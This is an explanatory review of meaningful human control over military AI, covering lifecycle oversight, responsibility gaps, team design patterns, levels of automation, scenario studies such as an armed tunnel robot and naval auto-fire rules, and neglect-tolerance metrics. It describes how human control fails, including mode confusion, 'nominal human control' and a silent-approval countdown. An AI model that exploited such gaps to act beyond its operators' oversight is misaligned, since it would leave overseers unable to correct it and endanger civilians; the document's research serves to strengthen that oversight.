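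In the follow-up workshop, the soldiers raised points that an engineer might well have missed. A robot whose eyes are 70 centimetres off the ground can overlook a victim whom a standing person would see. An enemy who spots the robot can expect troops to follow. Because missions seldom go to plan, the soldiers also wanted the robot to adapt the instructions they had given it beforehand. The study produced usable requirements before anything was built, which is the purpose of this stage. It cannot show that a design keeps its users in control, because it relied on eight people describing their experience of an imagined robot and had no alternative design for comparison.

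During *development*, programmers turn the requirements into software. Heijnen and colleagues warn against letting them settle moral questions as they do so. When a programmer at the gate-gun manufacturer has to label a picture of an overloaded delivery van as hostile or harmless, they are helping to decide who may be shot at, probably without realising it. The authors want the designers to settle such questions explicitly and developers to report back when a requirement cannot be met.

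At the *testing* stage, Boardman and McNeish want evaluators to formally assess human control as well as the machine's performance. They want this assessment to cover the full range of intended uses and to be repeated when the system becomes part of a larger one.

During *mission planning*, commanders adapt a general-purpose system to a particular place. Heijnen and colleagues think people often neglect this step, and found a lack of methods to support it. One option is to allow autonomy only in certain settings. Van Diggelen and colleagues give the example of Goalkeeper, a naval gun that can fire at incoming missiles by itself. Crews use its autonomous mode against fast missiles in open waters, where targets are easy to identify and falling debris does less harm. Van Diggelen's team suggests similarly keeping armed ground robots on open battlefields and out of cities.

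During the *mission*, operators monitor the system and intervene where they can. Where they can't, they rely on the limits set earlier. At the *debrief*, the unit asks whether people used the system as intended and whether anyone lost control of it. Boardman and McNeish think this review matters most just after a system enters service, after engineers retrain its model, and after a move to a new environment. A gate gun that had worked well in one city for a year would need another review before it moved to a city with different cars.

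### Who has control when everyone has a share

If legislators, engineers, trainers, commanders and guards each have some control, perhaps none of them has enough. Van Diggelen and colleagues recognise a version of this worry, which ethicists call the problem of many hands. When many people contribute to an outcome, it may be impossible to hold any one of them responsible. They reply that armed forces, lawyers and ethicists have developed ways to deal with this problem over centuries, and must develop them further for AI. Chains of command assign responsibility for the acts of subordinates. But a software engineer at a private firm is outside the chain of command, and a model that learned from examples can't explain how it interpreted an order, as a human subordinate could.

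The worry is especially awkward for this field because, according to TU Delft's *Project 6*, researchers proposed meaningful human control to close "responsibility gaps", cases where nobody can properly attribute an AI system's actions to any person or group. An account of control that reopened these gaps would defeat much of that purpose.

Flemisch and colleagues answer that only people with enough ability, autonomy and authority to control a situation have meaningful control of it, and that only they can be made accountable. Suppose the gate guns kill a delivery driver whose van the software had labelled hostile. The engineers understood the training images but had no say over where the guns went. The commander had the authority but relied on the software's accuracy without checking it. The guard had the authority to fire but only seven seconds to think. The rule provides important protection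 against making the guard a scapegoat. But nobody may meet the standard, which would leave the driver's family with no one to hold accountable.

Heijnen and colleagues take the more practical approach of assigning responsibility separately for each method. Those who develop a method must tell others about its strengths and limits, and those who choose to apply it are accountable for the consequences. For example, if the engineers told the commander that the software often mistakes loaded vans for car bombs, the commander is accountable for using it anyway, but if they withheld that information, the engineers are responsible for the failure.

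This works less well when each measure was adequate by itself and the harm came from their combination. Boardman and McNeish warn that people can have control of each system and lose it once the systems interact. The "flash crash" of May 2010, which Flemisch and colleagues discuss, is a civilian example. Trading programs belonging to many users helped cause a sudden plunge in the American stock market that none of those users had ordered. Heijnen and colleagues want people with an overview of the whole system to direct regular reviews, but they do not say who in a defence ministry would have that overview.

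A stronger reply would be for militaries to apply the conditions of Flemisch and colleagues before deployment instead of after an accident. For each foreseeable harm, the project would have to name at least one person with the ability, authority and time to prevent it, and could not field the system while any name was missing. This would come close to the Delft philosophers' tracing condition, which also requires at least one suitable person. Boardman and McNeish already include a record of who is accountable for the AI's effects among their examples of oversight during deployment, but the right to refuse deployment over a missing name would be new.

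Even a complete list of names would not help with a harm that nobody foresaw. Flemisch and colleagues concede that indirect control weakens as time passes and systems become more complex, until most people would no longer call it control. For example, the legislators and engineers can do nothing if a driver speeds towards the gate to get an injured child to the base's doctors.

This limits what a government can fairly claim when it says that people are involved throughout a system's life. British policy, which Boardman and McNeish quote, opposes weapons that lack "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement throughout their lifecycle". Depending on how officials interpret "context-appropriate", that could allow a weapon that no one can stop after launch, if people had carefully designed it, tested it and planned its use. Anyone assessing such a weapon should ask who could call off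 an attack, and until when.

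## Design patterns for teams of people and machines

Who can call off an attack, and until when, depends on how designers divide the work between operator and machine. HFM-247, the task group on human-autonomy teaming, wanted to help designers reuse good divisions of work, because solutions for one vehicle or cockpit did not work for another. For example, a spoken alert that suits a pilot may be useless to someone supervising six drones in a noisy control room. The group therefore tried design patterns, which describe a recurring problem and the core of its solution but leave out the details of any one project.

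### From buildings to drones

The architect Christopher Alexander developed design patterns in the 1970s. He thought towns and buildings consist of recurring arrangements, each of which is a response to certain pressures. One of his patterns is to put windows on two sides of every room, because people tend to avoid rooms with light from only one side. Software engineers adopted the format in the 1990s and gave each pattern a name, a problem, a solution and a list of consequences.

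A team design pattern applies this format to people and machines. It sets out the situation, the division of work, who holds control, the requirements, and the advantages and disadvantages. In *Meaningful Human Control*, a talk at a NATO seminar, Van Diggelen (2019) described a pattern for teleoperation, or steering a machine from a distance. It suits situations where the machine can do little by itself and skilled operators are available. It provides a single, clear point of control but puts a heavy load on the operator. Recording this disadvantage is especially useful because the next team might otherwise copy the solution without knowing its drawbacks.

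### HFM-247's candidate solutions

Lachter, Brandt and colleagues at NASA (2017) listed familiar problems with automation. People do not know when to distrust it, it breaks down in unusual conditions, and the pilot who then has to take over has no idea what is going on and no easy way to find out. HFM-247's candidate solutions address much the same problems.

*Dialogue management* determines who may start an exchange and what can wait. A drone that has lost its camera should interrupt the operator, but one that has finished a leg of its route need not. *Working agreements* settle in advance who does which tasks. IMPACT, for example, is an American project to let a few people command several teams of uncrewed vehicles. In it, a program creates tasks, for instance from chat messages, and assigns them to people or to software. The users' working agreement determines how much authority the program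 has to do this, and users can change any assignment by hand.

*Transparency* means showing the operator the reasons for a recommendation and the confidence level the software assigns to it. *Explicit communication of intent* means that a machine announces what it is about to do while there is still time to object. These solutions can interfere with each other, since every explanation and announcement adds a message for an operator who may already have too many. NASA's chapter for the group, *Human-Autonomy Teaming in a Flight Following Task*, describes a ground station for flight planning that combined two-way communication and transparency with an operator-directed interface.

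### The Dutch notation

Jurriaan van Diggelen works at TNO, a Dutch research institute that has done much of the later work on patterns. He wanted a notation simple enough for people from different professions to discuss, but structured enough for engineers to turn into a formal specification. In the version he and his colleagues use for military teams, round figures are people and angular figures are machines. A red block with an exclamation mark is a task that involves a moral decision, and a blue block is any other task. A heart on a figure means the team member can bring emotion and intuition to its work.

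In these patterns, a machine without moral competence may not do a morally sensitive task alone, but it may help a person with one. For example, software might estimate how many civilians an attack would endanger while a commander decides whether to order it.

Thick grey arrows join the pictures into a sequence. In one sequence, a drone surveys an area by itself while a person watches. When civilians appear, the person takes over and either keeps the drone low for a thorough inspection or sends it higher to protect the civilians' privacy. In another, the person decides before take-off that the drone may not fly low over civilians. In a third, the machine has just enough moral reasoning to recognise a sensitive situation and call the person. The person doesn't have to watch all the time, but if the machine fails to recognise the situation, nobody makes the decision.

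The arrow makes a takeover look instantaneous, but in practice the person must be available and know what is happening. Van Diggelen and colleagues warn that patterns support meaningful human control but don't guarantee it, because the human-machine team or its organisation has to create the right conditions. Similarly, according to *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a report on people working with swarms, control depends on what operators can see, whether they can override the machine and how their organisations judge their decisions.

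### Five patterns of control

*Team Design Patterns for Meaningful Human Control in Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence* (Van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Abbass, 2025) describes five patterns. As the numbers rise, systems become harder to design and test, and it becomes harder to say who is responsible for what they do.

**1. Real-time control.** A person gives an instruction and the machine responds at once. The person may steer continuously, like a soldier flying a small reconnaissance drone, or supervise and step in when necessary. Either way, the person needs a reliable link to the machine and an accurate, current picture of it and its surroundings, including legal and ethical matters such as whose home the camera is filming. The machine only has to follow instructions exactly, and if it does something odd, the person can correct it with the next command.

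**2. Distributed real-time control.** Several people share the work when it is too much for one. The Reaper, an American armed drone, has a pilot and a sensor operator side by side at a ground station, often with a mission coordinator and an intelligence analyst elsewhere. No one person needs the complete picture as long as the group as a whole has it. The aircraft must be as predictable as in the first pattern, but its crew must also devote attention to keeping one another informed. The Black Hawk shootdown of 1994 showed that a group can fail even when its members have all the facts between them.

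**3. Prior control.** A person gives precise instructions hours or days ahead, and the machine carries them out alone. Militaries may need this when real-time control is impossible or when a radio signal would give away their position. The person does not have to pay attention during the mission but must foresee every moral risk beforehand, which the paper calls "anticipatory awareness". The machine must follow its instructions exactly, and its surroundings must be predictable. In the paper's example, a drone photographs a village from low altitude on a route that avoids sacred buildings. If it meets an unexpected funeral procession, the person may have lost control.

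Van Diggelen and colleagues think the Harpy, the Israeli radar-hunting munition, can meet this standard, partly because its operator only has to predict the next two hours. That argument is much weaker for the Harpy NG, which can circle for up to nine hours.

**4. Goal-based control.** The person sets a goal and the machine works out how to reach it. As well as anticipatory awareness, the person needs to understand how the machine will pursue the goal in different circumstances. This doesn't require an engineer's knowledge, just as a driver using satellite navigation knows roughly what it will do without being able to explain the routing algorithm. The person must therefore be able to predict the machine's choices, as well as whether it will follow instructions, in every likely situation.

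The authors illustrate failure with *Slaughterbots*, a 2017 film made to warn about autonomous weapons, in which tiny drones hunt people from pictures of their faces. An operator could not reliably predict how such a drone would respond to a lookalike, a half-hidden face or a target in a crowd. The authors also rule out goals such as "win the battle", which are even vaguer.

**5. Human-machine teaming.** People and machines work on a joint task, communicating when they need to and working separately when they can. In the authors' example, two soldiers and two robot dogs search a house. The robots go ahead into tight spaces and alert the soldiers to a hidden compartment and a man in a closet. The soldiers don't watch the robots constantly, but they have to stay ready to act. They don't have to predict every movement if they can justifiably trust the robots to pursue the right goals and coordinate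 at the right moments.

In 2024, the authors judged that AI was not yet good enough for this pattern. AI agents have become far more capable since then, so lack of ability is now a weaker objection. Justified trust is still a problem because it comes from experience with a particular system. A new model may be better than the one it replaces, but the soldiers have not worked with it.

The five patterns are a selection from 27 possible combinations. The authors vary what the person controls, when, and who does the controlling, with three options for each. They leave out a car that helps its driver stay in lane, since driver and machine both steer in real time.

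### Enough attention, enough predictability

According to van Diggelen and colleagues, control is meaningful only if people have enough cognitive resources to exercise it and the machine behaves predictably enough in its setting.

The conditions are linked, since an unpredictable machine takes more attention. An operator who checks each of four drones for ten seconds every minute spends 40 seconds of that minute on checks. If the drones enter a crowded district and their behavior becomes harder to understand, each check might take 20 seconds. The operator would then need 80 seconds of checking per minute and could no longer keep up, although neither the drones nor the operator has changed.

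"Sufficient" has no numerical threshold, so each project has to find its own by testing. The conditions are also difficult to apply when a situation is both fast and confusing. A battle can easily combine speed, silence, poor links and large numbers, which Van Diggelen and colleagues say favour the higher patterns, with unpredictability and risk, which they say favour the lower ones.

### A ship and a swarm of boats

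In one scenario from van Diggelen's 2019 talk, small craft move towards a warship in waters where there are probably fishing boats too. To use invented numbers, twelve boats approaching at 40 knots from ten kilometres away would arrive in about eight minutes.

At first, an officer flies a drone over the nearest boats to see who is on board, which is real-time control. When all twelve boats turn towards the ship, one person cannot follow them, so three operators take four boats each and report to the captain. The number of boats triggers this change to distributed control, which can fail if two operators track the same boat while nobody tracks another.

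The next change depends on how much time the captain has. If drills show that the captain needs 15 seconds to decide about each boat, twelve decisions take three minutes, in which the boats cover 3.7 kilometres. If the boats are closer than that when the captain starts, some will reach the ship before the captain has considered them. The ship then has to rely on prior control. Before the patrol, the captain authorised the guns to fire by themselves at any boat that has ignored a warning, has come within two kilometres and is still approaching at more than 30 knots, unless an operator has marked it as harmless.

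Under this rule, the guns could kill a fisherman who panics and races past the ship to get away. An enemy who guessed the rule could also send harmless fast boats first, to make the crew switch the guns to automatic while civilian vessels are nearby. Prior control suits predictable surroundings, but the crew would use it when the surroundings were least predictable. Giving the guns a goal such as "protect the ship" would be worse, because the captain would know even less about which boats they would fire at.

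The handover also creates risks. An operator who doesn't notice the switch may think the guns are still waiting for approval and take too long to mark a boat as harmless. The software may also return control too late. If it hands the captain a doubtful case with five seconds left, the captain has the authority to decide but not the knowledge, and may be blamed for a decision nobody could have made well. The crew can reduce these risks by agreeing beforehand on who announces the switch and on a point after which the software may no longer hand back a decision.

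### Adding levels of automation

A design pattern shows how people and machines share a task, but the machine's share can be large or small. Engineers have long described that share with levels of automation, which run from a person doing everything to a machine acting alone. *Designing by Degree* (van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues, 2026) combines design patterns with these levels. The TNO team started from a NASA scale with eight levels and gave each a name.

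| Level | Name | Division of work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Human | The person does everything |
| 2 | Operated | The person does everything, with software as an aid |
| 3 | Informed | The person creates and assigns tasks; the machine carries them out under close supervision |
| 4 | Task delegation | The machine proposes tasks and the person chooses; if the person does not choose in time, the machine goes ahead |
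| 5 | Play delegation | The machine picks a ready-made plan, and the person has a limited time to veto it |
| 6 | Goal delegation | The machine creates and starts tasks to meet the person's goals; the person can intervene only afterwards |
| 7 | Mission delegation with veto | The machine runs the mission and informs the person only if the situation requires it; the person can override decisions already under way |
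| 8 | Mission delegation | The person sets the mission and has no further contact with the machine |

The team designed two interfaces for supervising uncrewed naval boats, one at level 4 and one at level 6. Two experts in naval operations tried them in a scenario that went from low urgency to an acute threat. Neither level was better throughout, so the team combined them and showed the result to two more experts.

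In the combined pattern, the software gathers and interprets sensor data at level 6, but the operator can still see the unfiltered data. The software then ranks possible actions and gives reasons for the ranking, which the operator can overrule. Routine manoeuvres, such as keeping the boats out of each other's way, happen automatically, but dangerous or escalatory actions need human approval. The experts confirmed that the best level depends on the situation and on the stage of the decision. The team also lists disadvantages, including "mode confusion", when operators misunderstand who is in control, and the risk that people rely too heavily on the software's early interpretation.

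In the mode van Tuijn and colleagues call human-approved execution, the machine acts once the operator approves or a visible countdown runs out. An operator who is busy with another boat therefore approves by saying nothing. Designers can lock critical tasks into this mode, but the countdown still applies. On Amoroso and Tamburrini's scale this is a veto, which they accept only for defence against objects such as incoming shells, and attacking boats usually have people in them. Holding fire when the countdown ends would fix that problem but could get the ship's crew killed. A navy should decide openly what happens when the countdown ends, well before a programmer has to pick a default setting.

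### Is the machine a teammate?

Some researchers object to the word "team". Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, argues that designers should build powerful tools that people direct, and that calling computers teammates encourages designers to make them imitate people. A human colleague usually notices when an order makes no sense, shares the danger and can be held responsible for a mistake. Soldiers who hear that a robot is on their team may expect some of the same from it and feel less responsible for what it does.

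Those who use the word can reply that it describes how work is organised, not what the machine is. A person and software that depend on each other still have to share information, keep track of each other's tasks and adjust when plans change. Teamwork also does not require equal authority. IMPACT includes an "ultimate override", which lets a person take full control without negotiating with the software and regardless of any working agreement. The Dutch notation also distinguishes machines from people by leaving the heart off machines.

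This is a good defence of the research, but it doesn't fully answer the worry about soldiers, who will hear the word without seeing the diagrams. The eight soldiers in the Dutch robot-dog study seem not to have needed the metaphor. They wanted the robots to play a supporting role and people to remain responsible. The first four patterns can also be described without the word, since each involves a person instructing a machine. The dispute matters most for the fifth, where control depends on trust and a misleading comparison could lead people to trust a machine for the wrong reasons.

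### Have users tested the patterns?

HFM-247 said that judging the pattern approach would require more research. Delft University of Technology's pattern library, *Team Design Patterns*, offers a useful standard. It describes a set of patterns for disaster response, each labelled "proto" if it is still under construction or "grounded" if it has support such as an experiment.

Few of the military patterns would count as grounded. The robot-dog study did not test any, because its designers had not yet committed to particular patterns. The five patterns of control rest on argument and examples. Van Tuijn and colleagues showed theirs to users, but comments from four experts on the interfaces cannot establish whether crews would make better decisions with them. The authors give the status of their countdown design as "concept".

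Emergency work provides better evidence. A student thesis, *Designing Adjustable Work Agreements for Hybrid Intelligent Disaster Management*, tested working agreements in a simulation with 13 professional firefighters and 11 TNO researchers. It found that adapting the AI's notifications and behaviour to each user probably improved the team's performance on decisions that involved values. This supports one of HFM-247's candidates, though nearly half the participants came from TNO, which develops the approach.

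Schoonderwoerd, van Zoelen and colleagues (2022), in *Design patterns for human-AI co-learning*, studied how people and AI learn about each other in a search-and-rescue task. They used the "Wizard of Oz" method, in which a hidden person plays the machine. Researchers can use this method to see how people respond to a pattern before the software exists, but they can't use it to tell whether real software would behave as well as the hidden person.

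TNO has also begun to measure control directly. Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025) developed an experiment in which people and an AI decide together which patients to treat first in a pandemic. A similar experiment could compare patterns by having the same naval crews face the swarm with level 4, level 6 and the combination. Researchers would record how many fishing boats the crews fire on and how many attackers they miss.

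Later work has supplied a notation, many more patterns and some small trials, but not enough evidence to judge the approach. The biggest gap is evidence that patterns can carry solutions from one system to another, which was HFM-247's original reason for trying them. In *Developing Team Design Patterns for Hybrid Intelligence Systems*, van Zoelen and colleagues (2023) turned specific designs from four use cases into more general patterns. That makes it easier to describe a solution to a team in another field. To find out whether the solution still works there, someone would have to, for example, build a pattern that helped firefighters into a drone control station and test it with drone operators.

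## Scenario studies of three military situations

Researchers can examine a design in an imagined mission before they are able to test it with real operators. At HFM-322, the 2021 workshop in Berlin, researchers did this for three situations: an armed robot in a tunnel, guns that defend a site against incoming fire, and a network of surveillance and reconnaissance systems.

Each scenario has a storyline, actors and critical decision points, where someone's choice can change the outcome. The experts then apply "titrations", a term borrowed from chemistry. They change one condition at a time and look for the point where control weakens. For example, if cutting a radio link weakens the commander's control but adding a second operator makes no difference, the designers should spend their money on the link.

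### The robot in the tunnel

The tunnel robot comes from "Killerbot", a scenario that Chavannes and Arkhipov-Goyal (2019) published in *Towards Responsible Autonomy* for a project financed by the Dutch defence ministry. In the scenario, the leader of Islamic State, Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, is hiding in 50 square kilometres of Syrian mountains, in uncharted tunnels that are probably booby-trapped. A Russian special forces officer, Major Strolsky, can send in either his men or the Crawler, an armed robot 60 centimetres high that fires when its software recognises al-Baghdadi's face.

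The software was 99.95% accurate in a safe test environment, and it continues to learn. The army has been evaluating the robot in Syria for two months. An engineer from the manufacturer has loaded the face and is urging the major to use the robot, because the firm wants its first real performance data. There is no time to discuss alternatives with headquarters. Iron ore in the rock blocks all communication from inside, so the robot would be on its own.

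The only question in the scenario is whether the major should send the robot, but the mission contains at least five decision points. The table shows how the four clauses of the 2019 definition apply to each.

| Decision point | Informed choice | Sufficient time | Influence | Wanted and unwanted effects | What an earlier decision could supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers prepare the robot | Fails: no tests in combat conditions | Met: two months | Met | Met: they can program limits as well as a target | A legal review before the robot left Russia |
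| The major decides whether to send it | Fails: he doesn't know who is in the tunnels | Fails: he can say yes or no but cannot find out more | Met | Partly met: refusing prevents a wrongful shooting but may let the target escape | Trials in an empty tunnel; conditions for use agreed with headquarters |
| The robot reaches the entrance | Fails, unless the major sees something new | Barely met | Met until the rock blocks the signal | Partly met: he can only call it back | An agreed list of reasons for recall |
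| The robot matches a face and fires | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Some protection against shooting the wrong man, much less against shooting one who surrenders |
| The robot comes out and the major decides what to do next | Depends on what it recorded | Met | Met | Partly met: he can keep it out but cannot undo a shot | A recording, and a rule that it stops after one attack |

Three of the four clauses are met while the engineers prepare the robot. The unmet clause, informed choice, would have been the easiest to fix, since two months was long enough to test the robot by driving it through a dark tunnel past volunteers. When the major has to decide, he has the authority to refuse but can't find out what such a test would have shown.

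The trial matters because the accuracy figure comes from a different environment. Suppose the figure means the software wrongly matches one person in 2,000, and the robot passes twenty people who are not al-Baghdadi. The chance that it shoots at least one of them is about 1%. If dust and darkness raise the error rate to one in twenty, the chance is 64%. The major doesn't know which error rate is closer to the truth. Because the software keeps learning, even a good trial would have tested an earlier version.

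If al-Baghdadi put his hands up, a robot with better recognition would still fire and so fail the Delft philosophers' tracking condition. Engineers could program it to hold fire when it sees raised hands, but they would have to foresee every such case, and the software would have to recognise each one in the dark. Prior control can therefore compensate for much of the uncertainty about who the target is, but much less of the uncertainty about what he will be doing.

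In June 2019, four groups of military, legal, technical and ethics experts discussed the scenario in The Hague. They raised the issues of surrender, human shields and the presence of civilians, and asked whether programming a robot counts as enough human control. Chavannes and Arkhipov-Goyal report that some participants said to "go for it" and others thought the robot was doomed to fail. Most were in between, with sharp concerns about control and dignity, but recognised that the robot was probably the most effective and least risky option in nearly impossible circumstances.

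Their worry about civilians was realistic. That October, American soldiers trapped the real al-Baghdadi in a tunnel in north-western Syria, where he blew himself up and killed children he had taken with him. A robot that only matched faces would not have checked whether children were nearby.

Titrations, or changes to the details of a scenario, can show what the experts disagreed about. One restores the link by having the robot trail an optical fibre, as some drones in Ukraine have done since 2024. The major could then see the man's hands and stop the shot, so informed choice and influence may both return, at least until the cable snags. Anyone who still objects must have a reason other than the lost link.

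Another variation of the scenario would lower the target's importance step by step. One group accepted civilian deaths because al-Baghdadi was so important, but set no limit on how many. Replacing him with a regional commander, then with a courier, would show at what point the group stops accepting civilian deaths. Making the unit Dutch would also help, since experts in The Hague may have trusted a Russian officer and manufacturer less than their own.

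In a further variation, the soldiers go into the tunnel instead. They would also be out of contact, so the major could not stop them from firing, but they could recognise a surrender and would be accountable for ignoring it. The lost link is therefore only part of the problem, which is worse without the soldiers because nothing else in the tunnel can make the judgment the major would have made.

### Guns that defend a site

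The workshop's second situation is the rapid defence of a site using MANTIS, a system that the German firm Rheinmetall developed to protect military camps from rockets and mortar shells. Its radars detect a shell, a control centre calculates the shell's path, and 35-millimetre guns fire rounds that scatter metal pellets in front of it. The crew has only seconds once a shell is in the air, so the important decisions come earlier. Planners choose where the guns stand and in which directions they may fire, and the commander decides when they may fire automatically. During an attack, the crew can order a halt, and air traffic controllers can warn them about friendly aircraft.

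With mortar shells, those earlier decisions can provide most of the control, because a shell carries nobody and few other objects fly like one. If a small drone replaces the shell, the crew has more time, because drones are slower, but knows less about the target, which could belong to an attacker, a journalist or an aid agency. A titration that changed only the warning time would not show this loss of information. Another titration keeps the shell but puts a village under the line of fire. The crew's task at the screen stays the same, but the planners' choice of firing directions can now endanger civilians.

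The Hague groups discussed two other systems for defending a site, and their opposite verdicts show why it matters to change one condition at a time. In "Defend", Danish ground robots with lethal lasers protect 1,800 Dutch soldiers at a camp in the Central African Republic, with no civilians in the camp or living nearby. Every group rejected the robots because the Dutch did not know what would trigger the lasers. In "Back to basic", automatic anti-aircraft guns protect Narva, a border town of 56,350 people that the scenario places in Lithuania, though the real one is in Estonia. The groups agreed to deploy the guns, though they worried that the guns might shoot down a civilian aircraft. One group said it would be unethical not to deploy them.

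The experts rejected autonomous weapons in a scenario with no civilians nearby and accepted them in one set in a crowded town. They may have cared most about understanding the system, or about whether it attacks people on foot or aircraft. They also noted that NATO had warned the Russians about the guns. Because the two scenarios differ in all these ways, comparing them can't show which difference changed the verdict. A titration would change one factor at a time, for example by giving the Dutch a year of training with the Danish robots while keeping everything else about the camp in Africa the same.

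The groups did not agree on an answer to that variation. Some participants wanted troops to train with such a system for several years before using it, while others thought test reports and similar data from a trusted ally might be enough.

### A network that watches

The workshop's third situation is a network of surveillance and reconnaissance systems, which can do harm without firing anything because people act on its reports. Suppose software combines data from drones and ground sensors into one picture for a headquarters. The commander decides what to look for, the software sets where the drones go, an analyst accepts or rejects each report, and an officer decides who receives it. All three people can intervene, but each sees only part of the process.

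Suppose the software moves a drone from a farm to a busy road, and a family arrives at the farm ten minutes later. The analyst still sees an image of an empty farm. He has plenty of time and full authority to reject the report, but nothing on his screen shows that the drone has left, so he has no reason to suspect that his choice is uninformed. An earlier decision could prevent this fairly easily by requiring every image to show its age and every drone watching a possible target to stay until a person releases it.

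Useful variations of the scenario (titrations) would remove an ally's sensors or double the number of reports. Changing who receives the reports is even more revealing. An old image of the farm is a nuisance to mapmakers, but it can lead an artillery unit to kill the family, although the network is the same. The control that a surveillance network needs therefore depends on decisions made outside it, which its designers may not know about.

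### The UN institute's exercises

The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) used scenarios on a much larger scale. *Table-Top Exercises on the Human Element and Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Persi Paoli, Spazian and Anand, 2021) describes six regional exercises held between September 2020 and June 2021 with 198 technical, military and legal experts from 75 countries. Governments nominated some of the experts and UNIDIR invited the rest.

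All four scenarios took place on land during a war between two states. They differed in whether the target was fixed or mobile, whether people were in it, whether its location was known, and how great the risk was to civilians and civilian infrastructure. The experts divided each attack into five steps: finding the target, fixing and tracking it, making the final checks, engaging it, and assessing the result. For each step they chose one of four kinds of control, similar to those on Amoroso and Tamburrini's scale: direct human control, human approval of specific actions, supervision with a chance to intervene, or full autonomy.

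The experts did not reach consensus, but few chose either extreme. They were most willing to allow autonomy in finding and tracking. When the risk to civilians was high, the lawyers leaned towards direct human control of the final checks, while the technical and military experts would also consider a machine that needed approval. The experts generally wanted the strictest control over engagement, except when the target was in a known place and there was little or no risk to civilians. In that case, they split almost evenly across all four options.

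Persi Paoli and colleagues conclude that a system that performs every step without human control or supervision is not technically feasible, militarily desirable or legally permissible. Autonomy in selected steps might be all three, depending on the circumstances. The feasibility judgment is now the weakest of the three, because the exercise assumed that technology would improve only incrementally over the following five to ten years, and AI has advanced much faster. The legal and military objections depend less on that assumption.

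The UN exercises had far more participants than the Berlin workshop, from many more countries, and their fixed set of answers makes disagreements between participants easier to compare. But their scenarios were not titrations. They used only four of the 32 possible combinations of five two-value conditions, so a change of opinion between two scenarios could have several causes. Bruun (2024), at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, came closer to titration with a scenario exercise that used variations of one system, the Alpha-100.

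The UN exercises also covered less of the process. After a pilot, the organisers dropped the decisions made before a mission to leave more time for the attack. They excluded surveillance systems and planning software too. The same limits would leave out the two months in the tunnel scenario when the engineers could have tested the robot, and would exclude the Berlin workshop's surveillance network.

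### What an imagined mission can establish

The tunnel robot scenario reveals a gap in the 2019 definition, which does not specify when people must have control. The major has influence until the robot enters the tunnel and none afterwards. Supporters of prior control and supporters of real-time control can therefore both accept the definition and reach opposite conclusions about the mission.

Scenario studies can also expose assumptions in their scenarios. In "Killerbot", the major must choose between using a robot and ordering a raid, but the scenario does not explain why his unit could not watch the exits and wait. In "Defend", many participants rejected the choice they had been given and asked for a partly autonomous swarm, with soldiers responding to any threat. This result is useful because a defence ministry may also consider only two options when it has a third.

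Neither the verdicts nor the agreement in Berlin shows how often real operators would fail. Persi Paoli and colleagues used their scores to start discussions, not as statistics.

Stress is also hard to imagine accurately. When the experts in The Hague discussed a planned live test of an armed drone, they objected that it could not test the chain of command, because the operators would know the outcome in advance and not feel the pressure of a real mission. The same objection applies more strongly to people discussing a scenario at a table, who can take twenty minutes over a decision that the major has to make at once.

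## Proposed measures of human control

A live exercise puts operators under more pressure than a discussion does, but its organisers must decide beforehand what to record. Without an agreed test, an armed drone could enter service because nobody could prove that its operator lacked "sufficient time" to stop an attack.

Miller pointed out this gap in 2021, and three years later the summary of the panel's symposium, NATO's *Meaningful Human Control in Information Warfare*, still listed robust metrics as work to be done. Boardman and McNeish, in *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, expect that testing HFM-330's draft requirements will often require trials with users, live or in a simulator. They also describe a risk that diplomats call "nominal human control", in which a person is present mainly to satisfy a policy and has little or no influence on the outcome.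 That person may have the same screen and abort button as someone with real control, so inspecting the equipment won't reveal the difference.

### Neglect tolerance

The oldest of these measures comes from robotics. *Experiments in Adjustable Autonomy* (Goodrich, Olsen and colleagues, 2001) describes work at Brigham Young University on an interface that would let one person manage several robots. It notes that turning away from a robot has much the same effect as a delay on its radio link, because either way the robot has to operate without input for a while. The paper draws a curve of a robot's effectiveness against the time since its operator last attended to it. The effectiveness of a robot driven by joystick starts high and drops almost at once, while that of a fully autonomous robot stays level but lower, because it can do fewer of the things its operator wants. The team's autonomous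 robot could only wander and map its surroundings.

In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich derive a single number from the curve, the neglect tolerance. It is the time a robot can go without attention before its effectiveness falls below a chosen minimum. Their example is a simple robot that travels in the direction the user gives it until it meets a tree or a rock, then stops and waits. More trees per acre shorten its neglect tolerance, so the measure depends on the setting as well as the robot.

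Suppose a robot's performance decays as P0·exp(−λt), where P0 is its initial performance, t is the time since the operator last paid attention and λ is the rate of decay. If Pmin is the lowest acceptable performance, the neglect tolerance is ln(P0/Pmin)/λ. With hypothetical values of P0 = 0.99, Pmin = 0.95 and λ = 0.01 per minute, the tolerance is about 4.1 minutes. The result depends heavily on the threshold, since lowering Pmin to 0.90 raises the tolerance to about 9.5 minutes without any change to the robot.

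The smooth curve is also an average over many trips. On any one trip, the simple robot moves at full speed until it hits a tree and stops, which may happen after ten seconds or ten minutes. An average is good enough for planning how to divide an operator's attention among robots that map a building, but it is much less reassuring if the early failures kill people.

Olsen and Goodrich suggest two ways to measure the tolerance. Testers can put the robot in a random place with a random goal and time how long it stays effective. Or they can watch someone use it and time how long after each instruction the user gives another or the robot's effectiveness drops below the threshold. The second method picks up problems the robot can't detect, such as heading quickly into a dead end, which looks like progress until the robot has to back out. But the result also depends on the user's trust, because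 a wary user steps in sooner. If users become complacent, the measured tolerance can go up even though the robot hasn't changed.

In *Validating Human-Robot Interaction Schemes in Multi-Tasking Environments*, Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues obtained their values by giving people a second task to do while operating a robot. In the 2001 plan for such a test, people would count down from 3,653 by sevens while steering a robot around the top floor of a university building. The arithmetic gives people a reason to neglect the robot, and the amount they complete indicates how much they neglected it.

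A designer can also raise a robot's neglect tolerance without improving the robot. Olsen and Goodrich point out that a slower robot takes longer to reach the next tree, so the user can ignore it for longer. A ministry that wrote a minimum neglect tolerance into a contract would also need to specify the robot's speed.

### Miller's ethical version

A drone can perform its task well while doing something terrible, so Miller proposed *ethical* neglect tolerance, which replaces task performance with the chance that the system enters an agreed ethical hazard state. The tolerance is the time the system can go unattended before that chance exceeds an accepted limit. For an armed drone, the hazard state might be that civilians are inside the area where it may fire and nobody supervising it knows, so only luck keeps them from being hurt.

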